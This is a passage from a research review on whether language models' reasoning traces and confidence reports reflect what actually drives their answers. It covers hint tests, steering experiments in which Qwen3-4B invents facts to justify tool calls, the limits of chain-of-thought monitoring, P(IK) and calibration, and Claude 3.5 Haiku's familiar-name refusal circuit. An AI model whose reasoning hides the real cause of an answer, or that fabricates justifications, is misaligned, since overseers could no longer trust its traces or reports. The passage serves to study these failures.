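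Claude explained the addition after it had answered, so the explanation was not part of a reasoning trace. In another example, the false step was in the trace itself. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer as 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but according to the graph, it got that number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to match it. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute, it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

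A hint test that checked only whether the trace mentions the user's answer could miss the problem with the cosine trace. The steps are in a sensible order and the arithmetic is correct, but the model had the conclusion before it wrote them. These examples were selected. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

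### Decisions before the first word of reasoning

Models sometimes favour an answer before they begin to reason, and the same may be true of actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a search function. The probes used the activations just before the first token of reasoning, and on two benchmarks they predicted tool calls with an AUROC above 0.9. The signal weakened early in the trace and returned by the end, when the prediction matched the initial one more than 80% of the time.

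That alone doesn't show that the models had decided. Many requests clearly do or don't call for one of the available tools, so a person could often predict the outcome from the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models towards or away from tool calls, using the average difference in activations between the two kinds of decision. At the strongest settings, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated task changed no decisions.

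In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards a tool call, it again wrote that the tool only controlled the volume, but then concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool.

Two other language models compared the steered traces with the originals. Among the traces in which steering towards a tool call changed Qwen3-4B's decision on the first benchmark, the two models classified 58 the same way. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had made up facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering away from a tool call more often led to hedging or changes of direction in the reasoning.

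The models could not have been expected to name the vector as the cause of their choices, so these traces are not failures of honesty in any ordinary sense. The steering also continued while the model wrote, so it could have affected the reasoning directly as well as the initial decision. Still, the experiment shows that a model can argue fluently for an action whose cause has nothing to do with the argument. In many cases, the models kept their original decision despite the steering, sometimes after a much longer trace.

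### Which steps change the answer

Even if a trace includes everything relevant, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by having the model continue the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in how often the model reaches its original final answer.

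In a geometry problem, one step that began "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" did not change the probability of the final answer. A later step that began "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers called a step consequential if it very probably changed the figure by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with its reasoning mode off, fewer than 2% of steps in the test set were consequential. The researchers asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. The best did better than chance, but scored only about a ninth of what an ideal judge could achieve given the random error in the measurements. A model trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on traces with wrong final answers, but only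 10–20% of it on traces with right ones.

A step with no advantage can still be essential. If a model always works out a certain subtotal before continuing, the answer may depend on that subtotal, but writing it down doesn't change any probabilities because the model was certain to write it. Advantage measures whether a step changed the course of the reasoning, which is only one sense of importance.

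Du and colleagues also applied the measure to a hint experiment. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, with or without a cue that suggested an answer. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of traces without the cue, but in only 15% of traces with it. In most cued traces, then, no step changed the likely answer much, including any step that mentioned the cue. This is another problem with counting mentions, because a trace can acknowledge a hint after the hint has already determined the answer.

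### Reasoning that has to be written out

Most hints in these experiments are easy to use. A model can read "the answer is C" and favour C within a single forward pass, without needing to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that the behaviour people most want to detect, such as planning sabotage, is more complicated and would probably need written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether traces become more informative when the hint takes work to understand.

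Researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty for math problems that the models couldn't solve on their own. The answers were whole numbers that are hard to guess, so a correct answer shows that the model used the clue. One clue was an exchange of emails about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. A later email explains that the answer to the math problem is 4 more than the solution to the brainteaser. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15.

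METR used a relaxed standard that counted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned using the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For example, suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the trace attributes the numbers to a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. The trace passes because it shows the calculation, even though it is wrong about the source. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, the researchers found only three possible failures. By the stricter standard of mentioning that the clue was used, the models remained unreliable even with complex clues.

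METR also built a detector that read the problem and the trace but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to need no written reasoning. Even if a trace doesn't state that the model used a clue, it can still contain evidence of it, such as an answer reached without solving the problem. However, models usually ignored the clues, so the researchers used an unnatural prompt to make them pay attention, and this prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

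Dhoot's replication on 11 models, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern. When given a simple hint, every model gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When using the hint required a calculation, the models gave the hinted answer about as rarely as with no hint.

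Necessity does not guarantee disclosure, however. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models on tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from patient records. They restricted the analysis to cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so it could not have settled on the diagnosis first and justified it afterwards. They then ran the model with and without a detail such as the patient's sex and compared how often it was correct:

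minimum share influenced = (rate with the detail − rate without it) ÷ rate with the detail

If a model is correct 60% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 45% when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least a quarter (15 ÷ 60) of the correct diagnoses. If fewer than a quarter of the traces for those diagnoses mention that influence, some traces leave it out. On the thyroid task, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and another clinical detail at least 24%, but the model almost never acknowledged either influence in its traces. A model has good reason to use these details, unlike a planted hint.

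Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the number of steps the task requires from the number the detail requires. A model may need many written steps to interpret the laboratory values, yet take the patient's sex into account in a single forward pass along the way. They also found omissions when the detail affected the written reasoning itself and could not be added separately. They hypothesize that traces become reliable only when a factor needs many consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it. If they are right, reading traces is more likely to catch a plan that takes many steps to work out than a bias that needs only one step.

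## Predicting whether the model knows the answer

A reasoning trace can leave out what produced an answer, but a system can also use a knowledge-state model, which at its simplest is a single number estimating how likely an answer is to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two such estimates that researchers still use.

### Two estimates from 2022

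P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being right. The researchers sample an answer from the model, then put the question and answer into a new prompt that asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They read the probability the model gives to "(A)" as the next token, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. If that probability is 0.8, P(True) is 0.8.

The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, its P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers. With twenty examples, P(True) became reasonably accurate, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

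The model also judged one of its own answers better after seeing five of its attempts at the question. Suppose it is asked who the third US president was, and its attempts are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. When it judges Monroe, the repetition of Jefferson suggests that Monroe is wrong. Seeing other attempts helped less with long answers, such as computer programs. Models of every size also judged the answers of smaller models better than those of larger ones, perhaps because a weaker model's mistakes are more obvious.

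P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know", and computing it requires no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network, called a value head, that turns the activations at the last token of a question into a probability. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question in a large trivia set. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know", so the head was trained toward a probability of two-thirds for that question. Training also adjusted the rest of the network, so the model that produces P(IK) is a modified copy of the one that answered the questions.

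### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate of whether the model knows the answer can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. A second model also gets seven right, but it states 90% confidence on those seven and 80% on the other three. Its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, giving an AUROC of 1, but it is overconfident because its average confidence is 87% and it is right only 70% of the time.

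The second model is more useful because a user who accepts only answers with more than 85% confidence will keep all seven right answers and none of the wrong ones. No threshold can do that for the first model. Yet the two models have nearly the same Brier score, a common measure that combines both qualities, with 0.21 for the first and 0.20 for the second. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

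Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, software can replace the 90 with 70. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely solved the problem on three tests. An adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can't improve discrimination.

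Two models' discrimination is harder to compare when one is better at the task. Psychologists have the same problem with people, and one of their solutions is a measure called meta-d′. Ordinary d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, such as true and false statements. Meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones. It is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to give ratings that separate right from wrong equally well.

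Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a score for self-assessment that adjusts for skill at the task. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is also 2, the ratio is 1, and the ratings are as informative as the answers allow. If meta-d′ is only 1, the ratio is 0.5, and some of the information behind the answers is missing from the ratings. Liu and colleagues point out that the method also separates self-assessment from a general tendency to be confident. However, it depends on assumptions about how the evidence is distributed, which some newer measures are designed to avoid.

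### New kinds of question

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) still worked on questions unlike those it was trained on. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model. The second version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming, so the school math problems in GSM8K were new to both versions.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
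|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained only on trivia was very good at telling which arithmetic questions the model could answer, but not much better than chance on story completion and GSM8K. Its calibration transferred worse, and on story completion it gave low scores to nearly every item, including those the model got right. Broader training didn't fully fix this, since it turned general underconfidence on GSM8K into overconfidence.

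P(IK) also changed when the prompt included extra information, although the training questions had come without any. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, and adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%. Correct hints for math problems raised P(IK), incorrect hints raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

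### Abstaining and looking things up

The simplest use of such an estimate is to abstain, or decline to answer, when the estimate is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) but also reduces the coverage (the share of questions answered). Better discrimination allows more coverage at the same risk.

One model can estimate whether another model's answers are correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. It predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained only on that model's record. In a test that allowed 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, its estimates gave 30% more coverage (the share of answers accepted) than confidence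 scores read from the much larger Llama 3 70B.

A system can also respond to a low estimate by searching for documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved documents to a model's prompt. The usual form does this for every question, whether or not the model needs them. In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai and colleagues trained a model to signal when it needs them.

The model writes its answer in segments, and its vocabulary includes extra "reflection tokens". One type indicates whether to retrieve documents. The other three indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model wrote, and how well the text answers the request.

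Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The model produces the token for retrieval, and a search program returns up to ten passages. The model then drafts a continuation from each passage in parallel and grades the drafts with the other tokens. If one draft gives 1932 as the opening date, but its passage gives 1932 only as the year construction began, the model should grade that draft poorly for support. The software uses the grades to choose which drafts to continue, and the process repeats for the next segment.

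The model learns these tokens from examples. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), a separate critic model first inserts the tokens into more than 150,000 training texts. The generator then learns to predict them like any other token and no longer needs the critic.

Self-RAG's training labels come from a critic reading the text, whereas those for P(IK) come from the model's own record of right and wrong answers. Self-RAG's generator can therefore learn that dates and names usually need a source without learning which ones it already knows. It may then retrieve well without estimating its own knowledge.

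### Combining skills and acting on the estimate

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested whether models can use knowledge of their own abilities to make decisions. The benchmark has 5,000 questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning, and covers 16 models from eight developers. It divides self-knowledge into four levels:

- Level 0 is judging one's chance of being right within a single domain.
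- Level 1 is carrying that judgment over to a task that needs the same skill less obviously.
- Level 2 is predicting performance on a task that combines two domains.
- Level 3 is acting on the judgment, for example by using a tool or asking for help.

Wang concludes that all the models are overconfident at Level 0, but the main measure doesn't show this. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answers and its accuracy when it answers normally. An absolute difference doesn't show which accuracy is higher, and neither accuracy is a measure of confidence.

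The bets are also hard to interpret. A model bets 1 to 10 points, which it gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, a bet of 6 gains 1.2 points on average and a bet of 10 gains 2. The best strategy is to bet 10 whenever the chance is above 50%, but a model that bet this way would look overconfident if its bets were read as probabilities. Wang acknowledges that the rule does not reward bets that match the model's confidence, and bases the main conclusions on the higher levels.

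At Level 1, the eleven models tested showed little transfer. Their accuracy in a domain correlated at only 0.02 to 0.18 with their confidence on tasks that drew on that domain indirectly.

The results for combined skills at Level 2 are clearer. If a model is right 70% of the time in each of two domains, and its errors are independent, it will get both parts of a combined task right only 49% of the time, so its confidence should be lower on these tasks. Wang asked the models how confident they were, from 0 to 100, on 112 tasks covering every pair of domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but no model got more than 54% of the tasks right.

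For Level 3, Wang gave the models 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. A domain counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. A "confident failure" was a part from a weak domain that the model attempted without help and got wrong. The table gives the average rate of confident failures under four conditions.

| Condition | Confident failures |
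|---|---|
| The model receives only the task | 60.0% |
| It also receives its own scores by domain | 60.5% |
| It receives its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside software uses the scores to hand parts of the task over | 14.3% |

In the second row, each model had scores showing where it was weak, yet it made just as many confident failures. This is a failure of control rather than monitoring, since the model no longer had to work out its weaknesses. The instruction helped somewhat, which suggests that the models failed partly because they didn't treat the scores as a reason to ask for help.

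The large drop in the last row is much less surprising, because the software hands over work in weak domains, and a part that the model never attempts can't count as a confident failure. A better test is how often the whole system succeeds. In 39% of cases, the software handed over something the model would not have failed. When the helper was right only about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than the drop in confident failures suggests.

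Twenty people who tried the tasks made no confident failures, but they also answered nearly all the knowledge questions correctly, so they had few weaknesses to manage. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model in the study, and most of the other models were older or smaller than the best available in 2026.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it. The main score compares how often it withdrew wrong and right answers:

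withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points. One that keeps everything scores 0.

Eight models averaged at least 15 points, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which led with 39.4, and GPT-5.4, which scored 27.9. Five others, including all four Gemini models, kept nearly every answer whether it was right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it got every question right on four of the five main tasks. More accurate models often ranked lower for withdrawals. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for withdrawals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for withdrawals.

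Accurate models make few mistakes, however, so their scores can depend on a handful of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 points on one task, but its accuracy there implies only about two wrong answers out of 88. If the five tasks count equally, that result accounts for almost half of the model's average. Cacioli also ran each test only once.

In a sixth task, the model chose whether to answer without help, take a hint, or decline. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without help 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it didn't adjust its strategy to the question. But an answer with a hint earns at most half credit, so answering without help is the better choice whenever the model has at least a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet was right on more than 90% of these items, so it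 lost little by answering nearly all of them without help.

### Stated confidence and computed signals

These models wrote down their decisions, whereas P(True) and P(IK) are numbers that software reads from the network. The estimates a model writes often disagree with those read from its network. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by giving six models the definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words and asking them to name each word.

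Their results also make it harder to say what counts as knowing an answer. When asked to name the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations alone, Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It could still pick the right word, "unilateralism", from four options, and it gave the right answer in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u". For English words that the models had failed to name, retries succeeded 11.2% of the time without a hint and 61.6% of the time with the first letter. The letter might help the model retrieve a stored word or just narrow the search, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Either way, the method Kadavath and colleagues used to label questions would count "unilateralism" as unknown.

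Before each attempt, the models also rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could recognize the word. These ratings predicted whether they would name it hardly better than chance, even when the researchers encouraged the models to use the whole scale. P(True) and the variation among 20 sampled answers were much better predictors. Both have an advantage because they require the model to answer first, but a probe that read the activations before any answer also did better than the written rating.

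Other researchers have found similar gaps. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in all three domains tested. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) concludes that, on its task, stated confidence mainly reflected whether the output looked plausible and was not a graded judgment of the reasoning behind it.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities may measure different things. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which models gave an answer and a confidence rating, then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities tracked correctness. Stated confidence might therefore be closer to a willingness to commit than to an estimate of accuracy.

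If the internal signal is better, a model could learn to state it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a method for reasoning models, which are often overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. A probe scores the model's traces, and software replaces the confidence stated in each trace with the probe's score. A judge then removes traces whose wording no longer fits the new number, and the model trains on the rest. This gives users of a text-only service an estimate that would otherwise require access to the activations. But the stated number can be only as specific to the model as the probe scores used in training.

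### What the estimate rests on

A model could predict whether it will answer correctly from clues that anyone can see in the question, such as an obscure topic or a yes-or-no format that makes a lucky guess more likely.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such clues predict whether a model will answer correctly. They used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which could recognise a question's topic and form but held very little factual knowledge. From the question alone, a classifier using this encoder predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 depending on the dataset. The highest score was on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, where a classifier that used Llama's own activations reached 0.89. Most of Llama's apparent self-knowledge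 on ParaRel was therefore available without access to its activations.

The researchers then split ParaRel so that the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions. The encoder's AUROC fell to 0.58 and that of Llama's activations fell to 0.70, which doubled the gap between them. This suggests that the activations contain information beyond the question's topic, though a larger outside model might find clues in the question that the small encoder missed.

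The evidence for self-knowledge is even weaker in very small models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt, which was no more than the random variation between test runs. Correctness can also be predicted from the answer itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did when models generated text normally.

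Models also seem to rely on public clues when they describe their knowledge in words. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a whole group of models knew the names. Among names the model demonstrably knew, its ranking had a correlation of about 0 with its own record. The models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew, so their reports had some value, but they mostly reflected how famous a name was.

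In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) used a game instead of verbal reports. A model first saw how well a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. For each new question, it could answer or let the teammate answer, aiming for the highest total score. Ackerman had already measured which questions the model could answer and how uncertain it was about each one. These measurements still predicted its choices after statistical controls for visible signs of difficulty, but the correlations were no higher than 0.3 to 0.5. The visible signs also strongly influenced its choices. Newer models generally did better, which suggests that the ability is limited but growing.

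P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, can be accurate. It also meets the internality requirement, because the model has not yet written an answer it could read. Grounding, privileged access and metacognitive representation are harder to establish, because the model could predict accurately by judging how difficult the question is. P(IK) rose when the rodeo article was added to the prompt, but this evidence is ambiguous because an outsider could also see the article.

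Kadavath and colleagues tested for this problem using two models of the same size trained on different text. They selected trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on questions only it could answer than on questions only the other could answer. General difficulty can't easily explain that pattern, but the effect was small compared with the overall accuracy of P(IK).

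Xia and colleagues similarly found that the average failure rate of the other five models on a word predicted a model's failure better than any probe of its own activations. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so this comparison could hide a small signal specific to one model. One way to look for such a signal is to compare a model's different answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions after accounting for difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

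In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where models differ. They found that a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over another model's in predicting whether the model knew the answer to factual questions, but no advantage for mathematics. They suggest that the advantage comes from memory retrieval, which could include an internal signal that a name is familiar.

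## A signal for familiar names inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has an internal signal that responds to familiar names and affects whether the model answers or declines. Lindsey and colleagues found it in the same study in which they traced how the model adds 36 and 59.

Language models learn to guess from ordinary text. When the researchers gave Haiku "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball", even though Batkin is an invented name. A sentence that starts this way almost always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologized and wrote that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. Later training teaches models to decline in such cases, and the researchers wanted to know how Haiku decides to do so.

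### Declining by default

Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when it questions a user's premise or writes that it lacks information. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group directly, which suggests that the group is active at the start of any reply unless something suppresses it. "Unknown name" features strengthen the group's activity. They also seem to be active by default, since a general feature for first names helps to activate them.

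In the Batkin question, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. The "can't answer" features have a stronger effect, so the reply begins with an apology. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the name activates features specific to Jordan, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Haiku declines unless something in the question activates the features for known names and answers, so the circuit doesn't need to detect that a fact is missing.

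The researchers found these features with the same replacement model they used for the addition example. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that this model replaces only part of the network. It copies the attention steps from the original model, so it can't be used to explain why Haiku attends more to one name than to another.

### Turning the features up and down

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the features' activations in Haiku itself. When they turned up the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Haiku stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes answered "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may be why it didn't decline in a full sentence.

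One result didn't fit the proposed circuit. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The interventions that did work required changes much larger than the features' normal activity on these prompts, so they show that the features can control whether Haiku answers, but not how much the features normally contribute. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

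### A familiar name without the fact

The circuit can fail when Haiku recognizes a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Haiku declined to answer when the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

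The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, and turning them up made Haiku invent a paper. Several of them were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers turned them down far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default refusal. Haiku then made a plausible guess based on what it did know, that Karpathy works on deep learning.

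This is a single example, but other models also recognize names without having reliable facts about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish language models at several sizes. At every size, the activations separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. Yet the models were reliable about between 0 and 19 of the 42 familiar athletes, depending on model size.

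False answers can also come from things a model has correctly learned. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may give Chicago as Obama's birthplace. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from less specific guesses in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much each model's predictions changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

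Associated errors looked much like correct recall inside the models. For Llama, existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. After being trained to decline, Llama declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

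Associations don't explain most errors, however. For the most popular subjects, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Some errors that depend on the subject may fall below the threshold, because it requires a larger effect than the average correct answer shows. Still, the figures suggest that a model can recognize a popular subject and make a guess that depends little on what it has learned about that subject.

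Fame by itself doesn't make a wrong answer more attractive either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists, and they made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as between a scientist and an institution or award. These questions don't test when a model declines to answer, so the result is compatible with Haiku's circuit. It suggests that familiarity affects whether a model answers more than it affects which answer the model gives.

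### Similar features in other models

Before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

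They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, and scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups. For known names, the score was:

separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that responded to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 85 points, the difference between the two. To score features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They judged each feature by its lowest score across the four categories, to avoid features that worked only for athletes or only for films. The best features came from the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the best feature for unknown names responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

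Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models and then tested them in the chat-trained versions. When they added the unknown-name feature to the smaller Gemma model's activations, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and changing the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-name direction reduced them much more. The weight change is an especially useful test because it removes a signal instead of adding an unusually strong one. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

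The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. Some parts of the attention step carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins, and these parts attended more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-name feature weakened this attention even when the name was known. The signal may therefore influence both whether the model answers and how it recalls the facts it needs. The graphs of Haiku could not have shown this effect because they treat attention as fixed.

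But features that recognize invented names don't always cause refusals. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) identified a feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model that responded to 88% of invented names and to no real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused. The feature was in layer 22 of 26, much later than those Ferrando and colleagues used, so it may have come too late to affect recall.

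Familiarity had a stronger effect in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered the model's activations while it answered questions about athletes. Steering away from familiarity raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards it lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent but false biographies. Steering with random vectors of the same size never caused refusals and often produced garbled text. But Brzezinka derived the familiarity direction from the same athletes used in the test and steered throughout each answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's own response to a name affects whether it refuses.

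A model can also have the signal and never decline to answer. Brzezinka trained probes that distinguished real from invented names in the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, yet none of the three declined once in 1,600 answers. Gemma 4 declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but 3% when asked about cities, so its refusals seem to depend partly on a learned caution about people.

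Even models that decline some questions may not do so by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a refusal, before it wrote anything. The parts of the network that favoured answering were generally in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

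Haiku's circuit works the other way round. The model declines by default, and recognizing a name overrides that default. The difference could come from the models or the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definitive answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, so recognizing a name would rarely have been enough to decide whether to answer.

### Familiarity and knowledge

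The name is part of the prompt, so the signal could be just another feature of the input, like the language of the question. In Seo and colleagues' terms, familiarity combines question-side information (how famous the name is) with model-side information (whether the model learned to recognize it in training).

Brzezinka's results show this dependence on training. PLLuM 12B is Mistral-NeMo with additional training on Polish text. For Polish names, the correlation between a probe's familiarity score and Wikipedia page views was 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo and 0.28 in PLLuM. The names and questions were the same, so the difference came from the models. Spelling may still account for part of the signal that separates real from invented names. A classifier given only the names' letter sequences reached an AUROC of 0.79, though the probes did better.

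Refusals can also follow cues that are weak evidence of what the model knows. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, all about events after a cutoff date meant to mark the end of its training data. Nearly all the questions about that period named a year. The model never declined the obscure questions about earlier events, though it failed about two-thirds of them. An outsider could have predicted much of this pattern from the dates alone.

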